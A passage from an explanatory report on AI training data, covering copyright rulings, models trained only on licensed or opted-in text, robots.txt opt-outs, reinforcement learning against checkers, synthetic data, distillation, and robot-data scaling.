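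A week later, a Munich court reached nearly the opposite conclusion about OpenAI. GEMA, the German songwriters' organisation, showed that simple prompts made ChatGPT reproduce the lyrics of nine well-known songs. The court held that the memorised lyrics were copies inside the model, and that the EU exception did not cover them because memorising goes beyond analysis. The rulings differ partly because GEMA had recognisable lyrics as evidence, while Getty accepted that Stable Diffusion did not contain its pictures. If other courts adopt the Munich view, training abroad will offer less protection. Developers could still comply by preventing memorisation, without giving up the ability to write songs.

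German courts have ruled more favorably for people who compile datasets. In December 2025 an appeals court in Hamburg ruled for LAION, which had downloaded a photographer's picture to check it against its caption. The picture agency's website had prohibited automated copying, but not in machine-readable form.

Privacy law offers a clearer example of a delay between countries than any from copyright law. In 2024 Meta postponed the EU launch of its AI assistant after the Irish regulator objected to training on users' posts, and it launched a limited version there in March 2025. The technology was already available elsewhere, so the delay affected a product in one region.

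### Why the law arrives late

Copyright owners usually learn about the copying only after a company has released a product, because training happens in private. The courts then take years to rule. Meta won its ruling 28 months after it announced Llama in February 2023, and the London judgment came 39 months after Stability released Stable Diffusion. Developers released several better generations of models during both cases.

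Copyright owners have more reason to sue once there is money to recover, and a popular product makes market harm easier to show. Lee (2025) told a Senate committee in July 2025 that 44 copyright cases against AI companies were pending in the United States. *AI Litigation v Licensing* (2025) notes that some companies face several plaintiffs and that licensing deals have progressed faster than court cases.

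Copyright law leaves a large developer with an uncertain bill that arrives after its model has begun to earn money. Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement was less than an eighth of the $13 billion in new investment it announced the same week. A small company may have to pay its lawyers before it has much income, as Ross did.

The law therefore deters small companies most when they compete directly with one wealthy owner of a distinctive dataset. It can also restrain a large company that depends on copyright owners' goodwill, as Google did in music. A well-funded start-up that copies from millions of scattered owners has much less to fear at first.

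Disclosing training data adds to the legal risk. Meta named Books3, a collection of pirated books, in its first Llama paper, and book authors used that disclosure in their lawsuit against the company. Meta revealed far less about the training data for its next Llama model. A Danish anti-piracy group had Books3 taken offline in August 2023, after companies had trained on it. The companies kept their models, but researchers who wanted to publish a dataset or check someone else's results lost access to Books3.

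## What do models lose when they are trained only on permitted data?

Researchers who want to publish their training data need material that won't be forced offline the way Books3 was. Several groups have tried to train good models on such material, and their results are the most direct evidence of what models lose when they are trained only on permitted data.

Permission can mean an explicit grant, such as an open licence, or just the absence of an objection, and the choice of definition greatly affects how much data remains. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from MINT-1T, a collection of web pages with pictures. Removing pages from sites known to forbid AI crawlers shrank the collection by about 2%. Keeping only pages from sites whose rules the team had on file would have shrunk it by about 96%.

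### Openly licensed text

*The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) collects eight terabytes of text that is in the public domain or carries a licence letting anyone use, change and share it for any purpose. Its 30 sources include research papers, government documents, Wikipedia, old books and open-source code. The team rejected sources with unreliable licence labels, because people often repost others' work under a licence they have no right to grant.

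More than half of the eight terabytes was code, and cleaning cut the total to 1.8 terabytes, or about 460 billion tokens. That is enough to train a model of about 23 billion parameters, by the rule of 20 tokens per parameter. A developer with a larger model would have to repeat the text or find more.

To isolate the effect of the text, the team trained identical 1.7-billion-parameter models on 28 billion tokens from each of several datasets. The table compares the cleaned Common Pile with FineWeb, a carefully filtered web dataset that includes pages regardless of licence.

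| Test | What it asks | Common Pile | FineWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Exam questions | 29.5 | 29.1 |
| ARC | School science | 38.0 | 38.0 |
| SocialIQA | How people react | 39.4 | 40.3 |
| OpenBookQA | Applying simple science facts | 32.4 | 34.2 |
| CommonsenseQA | General common sense | 29.6 | 33.6 |
| PIQA | Practical tasks with objects | 65.8 | 73.4 |
| HellaSwag | What happens next in an everyday scene | 39.9 | 48.2 |
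| Mean | | 39.2 | 42.4 |

Most of the gap comes from two benchmarks, PIQA and HellaSwag. Kandpal and colleagues cite evidence that HellaSwag scores depend heavily on text from personal blogs and tutorials, and on text about hobbies and sports, which the Common Pile mostly lacks. Scientists and programmers often publish under open licences, but people who blog about home repairs rarely think to do so. Training only on permitted data therefore changes what a model is good at as well as how good it is overall. The tie on MMLU is weak evidence, though, because guessing would score 25%.

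The team then trained Comma, a model with 7 billion parameters, on a trillion tokens, repeating many sources six times. It averaged 54.7 on eleven tests, ahead of Meta's first Llama model (53.4) and four others of the same size that had trained on the same amount of unlicensed text. But without the two coding tests, Comma averages 58.9, behind Llama and the three best of the others, which average between 59.7 and 59.9. These models were also a year or two older than Comma, and methods of selecting text had improved in the meantime. The FineWeb comparison is therefore a better guide to what models lose by training only on permitted text.

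A second version of Comma, trained on two trillion tokens, averaged 57.4, between Llama 2 (55.8) and an early DeepSeek model (58.8). All three are far behind newer models. On one of the coding tests, the second Comma scored 44.2, while Alibaba's Qwen3, with 8 billion parameters, scored 94.5. Licensing doesn't explain the whole gap, because Qwen3 trained on 36 trillion tokens. However, a developer limited to the cleaned Common Pile would have to repeat it almost 80 times to train on that many.

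None of the eleven tests measures knowledge of recent events or the ability to write fiction, so an average score would not show any losses in those areas. News made up about 0.04% of Comma's training text, and most of the general books were published before 1929.

Later licensed-only models have also been small. *Anchored Decoding* (2026) introduced TinyComma, a 1.8-billion-parameter model trained only on the Common Pile. It did better than other permissively trained models of its size but worse than Comma and models trained on unrestricted data.

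In a more extreme experiment, Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford trained talkie, a model with 13 billion parameters, only on English text published before 1931 (260 billion tokens). Willison (2026) notes that all of this text is out of copyright in the United States. They also trained a "modern twin" with the same design on FineWeb. *Introducing talkie* reports that talkie did worse than its twin on knowledge tests, but that removing questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap. The rest of the gap may come from subjects that old books cover thinly or from errors in scanning them. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) lists several similar models, none larger than talkie.

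### Pictures and video

CommonCanvas, an early image generator trained only on licensed data, used about 70 million Creative Commons photographs, a collection less than 3% the size of LAION's. The photographs lacked suitable captions, so the team used another model to write them. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) reports that people rated the largest CommonCanvas model about as highly as Stable Diffusion 2.

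This suggests that LAION held far more pictures than a generator of that quality needed. It doesn't show how much a model loses by training only on permitted data, because the two models differed in more than their data. CommonCanvas also got some indirect help from unlicensed material, since the model that wrote its captions had learned from ordinary web pictures.

A licence for a photograph may not cover what is in it. A photographer can license a picture of someone in a Spider-Man costume without owning any rights to Spider-Man. *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* (2026) shows that CommonCanvas can draw recognisable versions of Spider-Man, Mickey Mouse and Darth Vader. The paper also prints examples of Spider-Man and Mickey Mouse from the training set.

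*Opt-In Art* (2024) estimates that a third of the pictures used to train the first Stable Diffusion, more than 191 million, contained artwork. The team filtered art out of a collection of photographs and trained a new generator on the rest, intending to teach it a style later from a few examples. If a few examples are enough, artists who withhold their work can keep a style out of a model only until someone else supplies those examples.

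Companies now sell image and video generators that they describe as trained only on licensed data, including Adobe's Firefly and Moonvalley's Marey. As with Suno's licensed music models, the quality of these products doesn't show what the models lost by training only on permitted data. Measuring that would require training two versions of the same generator with equal computing power, one on licensed data and one on unrestricted data. CommonCanvas did not provide such a pair for images, and companies have little reason to publish one for video.

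### What an opt-out does

An opt-out is a signal by a site or rights holder that its material may not be used for AI training. Most site owners give it in robots.txt, which works like this:

1. The owner lists crawlers by name, such as OpenAI's GPTBot, and the parts of the site that each should avoid.
2. A well-behaved crawler downloads this file first and looks for its own name or for a rule covering all crawlers.
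3. If a rule forbids a page, the crawler skips it.

A robots.txt file can't stop a crawler that ignores it, and it doesn't affect copies already collected. Artists and writers also often have no say over the file on sites that host their work, as *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in* (2026) points out. Owners can add similar instructions to individual pages, pictures and recordings. EU law requires opt-outs to be machine-readable but doesn't specify a single format. In *AI preferences and opt-out signals*, the IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, recommends thirteen techniques.

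*Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (2025) finds that crawlers obey robots.txt only some of the time. TollBit, which helps publishers charge AI companies for access, found that 15% of AI page fetchers in Europe reached addresses that sites had put off limits, according to PPC Land. These fetchers collect pages to answer users' questions, so crawlers that gather training data may comply more or less often.

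Blocking AI crawlers can also hurt a site. PPC Land cites research from Rutgers and Wharton in which news publishers that blocked the crawlers lost about 7% of their weekly traffic within six weeks. A publisher that loses traffic this way may let the crawlers back in.

### How much of the web is closed?

In the best-known audit, the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers, examined 14,000 web domains that supply text to common training sets. About 1% of the sites fully barred AI crawlers in mid-2023, and 5% to 7% did a year later, according to 404 Media's *The Backlash Against AI Scraping Is Real and Measurable*.

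The loss looks more serious when measured by text instead of by sites. FlowingData's *Decline in data for AI bots to scrape* (2024) quotes the audit's estimate that robots.txt blocked at least 5% of C4, a widely used web dataset, but at least 28% of its most important and best-maintained sources. Terms of service restricted 45% of C4. A developer who honours robots.txt but not terms of service can therefore still use much of the text whose owners restrict it in their terms.

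More recently, Andrews reports in *Four in 10 sites block AI bots with robots.txt* that nearly 40% of the world's top sites are closed to AI crawlers that obey robots.txt. The figure comes from Zyte, which sells web-scraping services. It covers popular sites, while the audit examined sources of training text, so the difference doesn't mean that restrictions have grown sixfold since 2024.

Zyte's *State of Web Access 2026* (2026) also reports that rules against GPTBot outnumber rules allowing it by five to one, and that the ratio for Common Crawl's crawler is twelve to one. Newspapers are the most frequent blockers. Blocking Common Crawl hurts universities and small companies most because they rely on its public archive, while a large company can run its own crawler or pay for access.

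Some site owners have become more selective about which crawlers they block. TechnologyChecker's *We Analyzed robots.txt Across Cloudflare's Network* (2026) found that sites block crawlers that collect training data more often than those that fetch pages for answers. The number of rules allowing GPTBot had tripled in a year, although it had been the most blocked AI crawler early in 2026.

### Leaving out the sites that object

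In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) tested how much models lose when developers honor these objections. They took an educational subset of FineWeb and removed every site that was blocking AI crawlers in January 2025, which cut the text by 8%. They trained two identical 1.5-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens each, one drawn from the full text and the other from the filtered text.

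The model trained only on permitted data showed no loss of general knowledge. It averaged 42.8 across ten tests, while the model trained on the full text averaged 42.5. Removing another 1,158 news publishers from the training data left the average at 42.6. The restricted model did worse on facts from tables and lists, and on false claims written to mislead it.

Both models had far more text available than they used, so the experiment shows the effect of losing particular sites, not of running short of text. Much of the lost material also remained on other sites. Before the removal, 0.354% of documents shared a run of 50 words or word pieces with an article from the *New York Times* site. Afterwards, 0.267% still did, often because other sites had republished the articles. A site's opt-out doesn't cover those copies.

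The team also wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions about *New York Times* articles. The model trained on the full text got 28.9% right, and the restricted model got 27.5%. Fan and colleagues treat this as a loss of specific knowledge, but a gap that small on 1,000 questions could easily be due to chance.

The evidence of a loss is stronger in medicine. Researchers took a model trained on 1.6 trillion tokens of permitted data and trained it on 100 billion more, with or without medical sites that had opted out. Including those sites raised the model's score on biomedical research questions from 61.4 to 63.0, and on a test of health and science claims from 44.5 to 46.9. In a similar experiment with only 100 billion training tokens in total, the gains were absent or tiny. Experiments with short training runs may therefore underestimate what specialist sources contribute.

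Requiring an explicit licence would exclude much more training data in medicine. *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026) describes a fine-tuning set of 2,657 biomedical articles, of which only 1,431 had a suitable licence. Its author released a model fine-tuned on those 1,431 and kept private the one fine-tuned on the full set.

### Apertus

In *Apertus*, Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) applied the same idea on a much larger scale. The Apertus models, from Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre, have 8 and 70 billion parameters and were trained on 15 trillion tokens. The researchers applied opt-outs as of January 2025 to pages collected as far back as 2013, which removed about 8% of the English text and 4% of the text in other languages. They treated a missing robots.txt file as permission, so the models were not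 trained only on licensed data.

The larger Apertus model averaged 42.6 on a group of reasoning, mathematics and coding tests before fine-tuning. Version 1.5, released in October 2026, averaged 58.3 under the same opt-out rule, so the opt-outs can't have caused the weakness it overcame. Xu and colleagues had continued the training with more mathematics and code in its final stage, among other changes.

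Apertus is still far behind a Qwen3.5 model with 27 billion parameters, which scored 82.8 on those tests. But on multilingual tests, the smaller Apertus 1.5 slightly beat a Qwen3.5 model of about its own size, 49.5 to 48.3. Neither comparison isolates the effect of the opt-outs, because the developers also used different methods and amounts of computing power. Fan and colleagues, several of whom also worked on Apertus, left open whether larger models lose more.

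Apertus 1.5 may also have benefited indirectly from restricted material. Its training data include synthetic text, and in the team's fine-tuning experiments about a third of the conversations contained reasoning written by larger models. If those models learned from sites that had opted out, some of that knowledge could reach Apertus through distillation. Kandpal and colleagues excluded model-generated text from the Common Pile because the legal status of such text was unclear.

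### Newspapers and novels in Norway

Norway's government wanted to know whether authors deserved payment for AI training, so it asked the National Library to measure what their work contributed. *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* (de la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2024) describes the result. The library had digitised almost every book in Norwegian and most newspapers, and rights holders agreed to let researchers use them.

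Researchers trained models with 7 billion parameters for the same number of steps on two datasets. The first had 40 billion words from web pages, public documents and other sources. The second added books and newspapers controlled by publishers, for a total of 82 billion words. The additions improved the average score by 6.7%. Some of that gain may come from more varied text of any kind, since the second dataset also contained more text in other languages.

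To compare types of writing, the team gave the first model extra training on different parts of the collection. Newspapers raised its average score by 6.4%, while fiction lowered it by 1.4%. But the version trained on fiction produced the most varied text, and the researchers called for new tests of creative writing and plot comprehension. A scheme that paid writers based on the average score would have given novelists nothing, even though their books had improved the variety of the model's text, which readers value.

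The benefit of the books and newspapers almost disappeared when the team started from Mistral 7B, an open-weight model trained mainly on English. Mistral had not disclosed its training data, which may have included similar books and articles. A developer who builds on such a model can seem to need no copyrighted text because the model's original developer already trained it on some.

After the team shared its findings, some rights holders demanded a new reading of the agreements covering part of the smaller dataset. The team could not release the original models, so it removed about a billion words of newspaper text and trained new models, which performed about as well.

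## What happens where no suitable data exist?

Norway's National Library could test what books and newspapers contribute to model training because it had already scanned them. No such archive exists for some capabilities. Nobody can collect worked solutions to problems that nobody has solved, and very few recordings show what a robot's joints did while it loaded a dishwasher. Developers work around these gaps by letting models practise on problems whose answers can be checked automatically, having models write training data, or paying people to make it.

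### How AlphaZero learned without human games

Deep Blue's designers had 700,000 grandmaster games to draw on. DeepMind's AlphaZero used none. It started from random play, knowing only the rules, and within 24 hours played chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi better than any person, according to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017). Its training repeated one loop:

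1. A neural network looks at a position and estimates how good each legal move is and who will probably win.
2. The program uses those estimates to search ahead, then picks a move. It plays both sides until the game ends.
3. The rules determine the winner.
4. The program adjusts the network to bring its estimates closer to the search's choices and to the actual result.
5. The improved network plays the next games.

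Leaving aside a small penalty on large parameters, step 4 reduces this error for each position:

error = (z − v)² − Σ πₐ log pₐ

Here z is the result (1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss) and v is the result the network predicted. For each move a, pₐ is the probability the network gave it and πₐ is the share of the search that went to it. Searching ahead finds better moves than the network does alone, so the network always has a slightly stronger player to imitate, which is the same network combined with search.

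The method replaced recorded games with computing power. AlphaZero played about 44 million games of chess against itself before it beat Stockfish, the best chess program of the time, according to *Reinforcement Learning and Life Cycle Assessment for a Circular Economy* (2025). That is over 60 times the size of Deep Blue's collection. DeepMind used 5,000 of Google's specialised chips to generate AlphaZero's games.

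DeepMind's *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (Silver et al., 2017) compared two networks of the same design, one trained on expert human games and one that learned by playing against itself. The network trained on human games was better at first, but the self-taught one overtook it within a day.

Go and chess are unusually favourable cases. The National Academies point out that programs can improve at games without more data because people know the rules completely, whereas the rules of most biology are unknown. The skills a network learns from self-play are also narrow. *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that an AlphaZero network trained on chess cannot play Go well.

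### Attempt, check, reinforce

Mathematics and programming have no opponent to play against, but a program can often check the answers. When DeepSeek trained its reasoning model this way, the model wrote 16 attempts at each problem and a checker marked them. DeepSeek then scored each attempt against the rest of its group:

score = (r − mean of r) / (standard deviation of r)

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are right, with r = 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Each right attempt then scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes the tokens in the right attempts more likely and those in the wrong attempts less likely. If only one attempt is right, it scores +3.87, so a rare success has a large effect. If all 16 are wrong, they all score the same and the model learns nothing from the problem.

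For code, the checker usually runs tests, which can miss faults. Proofs allow stricter checking. Lean, a program for writing formal mathematics, tests whether each step follows from the definitions, assumptions and earlier results, as Yates explains in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (2026). DeepMind's AlphaProof practised on millions of problems with Lean as its checker. In 2024 it solved three of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students.

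### The proofs of 2026

In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's model Claude announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are spread out. Maier's *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (2026) reports that they released the proof only as Lean code, with no paper. Alpöge explained that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to Torres's *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (2026).

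The communities that maintain Lean and its main library, Mathlib, confirmed the proof the next day. According to Torres, they had to establish that the formal statement means what mathematicians mean by the hypothesis, and that the code compiles, proves that statement, and doesn't exploit a bug in Lean. Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026) quotes their announcement of "full confidence that Alpöge's proof of the Riemann Hypothesis is correct".

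That autumn, OpenAI's models also proved that the exponent of matrix multiplication, which measures how fast the work grows with the size of the matrices, is exactly 9/4 (Maier, *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, 2026). They disproved the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which concerns paths along the edges of many-sided shapes (Kalai, *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False*, 2026). Lean has checked both results. In December, Anthropic published Claude's counterexample to the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about linear operators, and that proof also passed computer checks (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?*, 2026).

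These results strongly suggest that recorded examples don't set the limit of what AI can do. No training set contained a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, because none existed. Developers who want a model to be better at mathematics can now look for harder problems and more computing power instead of more solved examples.

People still contributed a good deal. Alpöge worked on the proof with Claude for months. He says he started the search in an easier area of mathematics, then moved it to one where he hoped to combine two ideas. Claude made a key suggestion near the end, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). By contrast, OpenAI released 377 results in October, most of which came from a single prompt. Checking a finished proof in Lean doesn't show how the model learned to find it, so the proofs are weaker evidence about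 training against checkers than AlphaProof is.

### What human text contributed

The main reply is that, unlike AlphaZero, these models were first trained on an enormous amount of human writing. This matters because, under the scoring formula, a model that solves a problem once in a million attempts would go through an average of 62,500 groups of 16 for each success. An untrained model choosing at random from 100,000 tokens would produce a particular ten-token answer once in 10⁵⁰ attempts. Random chess moves sometimes end in checkmate, so AlphaZero had something to learn from at the start.

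Researchers disagree about how far practice can then take a model. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, compared models before and after training against checkers. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models solved more problems when given hundreds of attempts, which suggests that practice had mostly made existing abilities dependable. In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained for longer on more varied tasks, and their model solved some problems that the original never solved, however many attempts it had. Both teams used models far smaller than those behind the 2026 proofs.

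The Riemann proof drew heavily on human work. Torres reports that the number theorist Filippo Nuccio told Quanta Magazine the argument uses most of the number theory of the last 50 years. The code also builds on Mathlib, which volunteers had spent years writing and organising. Mathematics therefore had a large written record and a strict checker, and few other fields have both. The available data seem to have determined where practice could start, but to have had much less influence on how far it went.

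### Training on text that models write

Developers can also have a model write the missing examples. In *Textbooks Are All You Need*, Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues at Microsoft (2023) trained a small coding model, phi-1, on about 6 billion tokens of carefully selected web text and code and 1 billion tokens of textbook-style explanations written by OpenAI's GPT-3.5. After this training, the model solved 29% of the 164 problems OpenAI had used to test Codex, about the same as Codex, which had nine times as many parameters. Further training on fewer than 200 million tokens of synthetic exercises raised its score to 50.6%.

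The exercises looked a lot like the test, so part of the gain may come from practice at that kind of question. When the team removed the exercises closest to the test problems and retrained the model, it still did well. But GPT-3.5 could write the exercises only because it could already program.

Errors can build up when models learn from other models' text. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it write a replacement dataset, trained the next model on that, and repeated the process. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

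When each model is trained on text generated by the previous one, rare material disappears first. If a word makes up one in every 1,000 words, a sample of 1,000 words will miss it about 37% of the time. A model trained only on a sample that misses the word can't learn it, and neither can any later model in the chain.

The damage depends on throwing the original text away, which developers have no reason to do. When Shumailov and colleagues kept 10% of it in each generation, the models got only slightly worse. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) uses a simple statistical model to compare replacing old data with adding to them. If each generation's data replace the last, the error after n generations is n times the error after one, but if new data are added to the old, the error never exceeds about 1.64 (π²/6) times the first. The web is closer to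 the second case, since old pages mostly stay up when new ones appear.

Even when training on synthetic data doesn't cause model collapse, a model can't generate facts it never learned. Pairing the model with a checker helps more than using it alone, because discarding wrong attempts adds information the model did not have.

### Distillation and the dispute over Chinese models

Distillation uses a stronger model to generate synthetic training data. Guo and colleagues had DeepSeek's finished reasoning model produce most of a set of 800,000 examples, then fine-tuned smaller models on the set. A Qwen model with 32 billion parameters then scored 72.6% on the AIME mathematics competition. The same model scored 47.0% when they instead trained it against a checker.

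For the smaller model, distillation was both better and cheaper, but only because DeepSeek had already built the larger model. Distillation therefore affects how quickly other developers catch up with a capability more than which capability appears first. It also weakens any control over the original data, as the record labels' complaint about Suno's v6 suggests.

The companies that build the strongest models rely on contracts to stop others from using their models' answers to build competing models. US copyright law protects only works with a human author, so it gives these companies little claim to the answers. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict customers from using outputs this way, but a contract binds only those who agree to it, and other people may find the same answers on public web pages. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that DeepSeek's pretraining data included pages with many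 answers generated by OpenAI's models, from which its model may have learned indirectly.

On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Distillation is common and not in itself illegal. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) reports that, in talks with the United States that July, Chinese officials defended it as a standard technique.

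An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. DeepSeek's success with automated answer checkers supports the second view, because the model found its own solutions. But the experiment doesn't settle the matter, given what the pretraining data contained.

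### Why there is no web of robot movements

Text suits language models because it already contains what they have to produce, the next word. A video of someone folding a shirt shows the hands but not how hard they gripped or what commands would make a robot do the same. Those commands also differ from one robot to another. Factories have plenty of robots, but most repeat a few programmed movements, so a year of their records may contain little that is new.

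Language models could plan household jobs before they could carry them out. In 2022, Google's SayCan used a language model to break a job such as cleaning up a spill into steps, but separate software had to move the robot (Williams, *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, 2026). The next year, Google trained a model that already understood text and pictures on 130,000 robot demonstrations. The resulting model, RT-2, could take images from the robot's camera and output the gripper's position and rotation.

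Most demonstrations come from teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot through the task. Developers may need hundreds of repetitions for one task, according to *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, a Scientific American interview with the designer of a set of robot challenges. He had expected inserting a key and spreading peanut butter to require a sense of touch, but the company Physical Intelligence did both without it, using cameras and more demonstrations.

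The available recordings have grown very quickly. In the table, a trajectory is one recorded attempt at a task.

| Collection | Year | Size | What it records |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-2's robot data | 2023 | 130,000 demonstrations | Google's robots doing simple tasks |
| Open X-Embodiment | 2023 | Over 1 million trajectories | 22 kinds of robot, pooled from many laboratories |
| DROID | 2024 | About 95,000 trajectories, or 500 hours | One kind of arm in 86 settings |
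| Galaxea Open-World | 2025 | About 500 hours | Two-armed mobile robots doing household tasks |
| Generalist's GEN-0 data | 2025 | 270,000 hours | Handling objects in homes, warehouses and workplaces |
| Generalist's GEN-1 data | 2026 | Over 500,000 hours | People working with wearable pincers |

The DROID and Galaxea figures come from the *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* (2026). Alibaba's Qwen team kept only three parts of Open X-Embodiment, totaling about 600 hours, so curation matters for robots as well. The largest figures come from two publications by the start-up Generalist, *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* and *GEN-1*.

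Generalist got so far ahead partly by collecting data without robots. People wear its pincers while they work, and the device records small movements and what the wearer sees, according to *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability*. At $20 an hour, half a million hours of recording would cost $10 million in wages, which is little compared with what AI companies pay for computing. The company also avoids most copyright disputes by making the recordings itself. Half a million hours is still a small amount next to online video, since people upload that much to YouTube in about 17 hours.

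### Does more robot data help?

The measurements so far suggest that it does. *GE-Act 2.0* (2026) trained versions of one model on growing amounts of data and tested them on tasks and settings unlike those in training. On the main robot, success rose as follows:

| Hours of training data | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 300 | 17.1% |
| 1,200 | 22.6% |
| 5,000 | 27.3% |
| 30,000 | 44.1% |

The last sixfold increase in data helped more than the previous seventeenfold one, so there is no sign of a ceiling. But the experiment did not hold computing power fixed, so some of the gain may come from longer training. A second robot had much less data, but it flipped objects successfully 20% of the time after barely an hour of recordings of that skill. Some of what the model learned from one robot evidently carried over to the other.

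Video of people may help fill the gap. *EgoScale* (2026) trained models on between 1,000 and 20,000 hours of first-person video of people using their hands, and found that prediction error followed a simple rule:

error = a − b log D

D is the number of hours, and a and b are constants fitted to the results. Each doubling of the video cut the error by the same amount, and performance on real robots improved along with it. The fit was nearly perfect, but it is based on five points. The rule also can't hold forever, because the error would eventually fall below zero. *UniWAM* (2026) found a similar pattern for robot recordings mixed with human video, but the human video helped only once the training data reached about 1,000 hours.

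By these measurements, robots' ability to handle objects is limited by data. Generalist nevertheless used the heading "Robotics is No Longer Limited By Data" for its account of GEN-0. That claim is hard to reconcile with its results, since its models kept improving with more data, and it then collected almost twice as much for GEN-1.

More hours of varied tasks may not improve all of a robot's abilities equally. *The Curse of Precision* (2026) distinguishes breadth, the ability to cope with new objects and places, from precision. Varied data and web pretraining improve breadth, but a robot's precision still depends on its recordings of skilled handling.

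### What robots could do by late 2026

The best result from a real factory was on a narrow task. On 10 November, *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced Google DeepMind's newest model for controlling robots. In a trial on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, humanoid robots picked loose metal brackets out of bins and put them in the right containers with 96% success, according to Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026). One Gemini model kept track of the job while another controlled the arms and hands.

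Google called the trial a proof of concept and did not disclose the number of attempts or how long they took, as 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) points out. If the 96% refers to single brackets, a robot would get all 20 in a set right only 44% of the time. In results from July, the previous model's success varied widely by task. It succeeded in 92% of attempts to unscrew a light bulb but only 36% of attempts to screw one in, according to humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*.

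EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026) reports that Google calls the need for large amounts of physical data a difficulty and says simulation can help. The company used its general model, Gemini 4 Argon, to turn real scenes into simulated training data. A simulator can also check results, because the program tracks whether the robot fell over or the part went in. Simulation works less well for soft, slippery or breakable things, whose behaviour is hard to calculate accurately.

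General language models then improved faster than the robot-data explanation would predict. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested them on controlling a simulated humanoid with 29 joints. Each model had five practice attempts per task and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then attempted ten tasks, each in ten new scenes. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 43.

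Astra was perfect at playing a toy piano, moving beads on an abacus and fitting a part on a conveyor. But the models struggled with everyday handling, the kind of skill least recorded in writing. Across all the models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and no model got a piece of laundry into the washing machine and left it there.

Tests on physical robots show the same rapid improvement. The average success rate of OpenAI's models on 16 tasks for a two-armed robot rose from 19.6% to 41.2% in two months, according to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra also unfolded a T-shirt, which no model had done in 143 earlier attempts. In an index by the start-up Playground, general language models now rank first and second, ahead of every model built specifically for robots.

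Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) finds that a language model's skill with robots usually follows its skill at coding. This fits how the models control robots, which is by writing programs. But Astra's odds of beating a rival are about nine times what its coding scores would predict. Playground suspects that the companies fine-tuned their newest models for robots, but can't confirm this from public results. If they did, robot data or simulated practice contributed to the models' skill.

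The models may also depend on robot training that other people did. By August 2026, Anthropic's Frontier Red Team had found that language models mostly failed when they drove a robot's joints directly, but could complete real tasks when they supervised a controller that engineers had already trained. The models are also slow. Playground reports that on the hardest tasks in one test with real robots, the best language model finished one in ten, and each success took about 30 minutes and cost about $115 in computing.

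## Does opening or closing access to data change what gets invented?

A start-up can pay people to record themselves handling objects, but it can't put cameras on every street in a city, so it has to get that kind of video from the police. Governments and companies control a lot of data like this. When they open it to one group but not to a similar one, economists can compare what the two groups invent.

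### Police cameras and Chinese face recognition

Chinese police forces hire private companies to run face recognition on their camera networks. A 2018 contract in Heilongjiang province required a system that could store and analyse at least 30 million face images. A company doing this work can train its software on the footage, then adapt the software for shops and other private customers.

Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2022), in *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, tested whether such data lead to more commercial products. Comparing companies that had police contracts with companies that had none would mix up the data with the money, prestige and political connections that also come with a contract. The team therefore looked only at companies with police or similar security contracts, 919 in all. They called a contract data-rich if the local authorities had bought more high-resolution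 cameras per person than the median, and data-scarce otherwise. They then counted the new commercial programs that each company had registered three years after its first contract:

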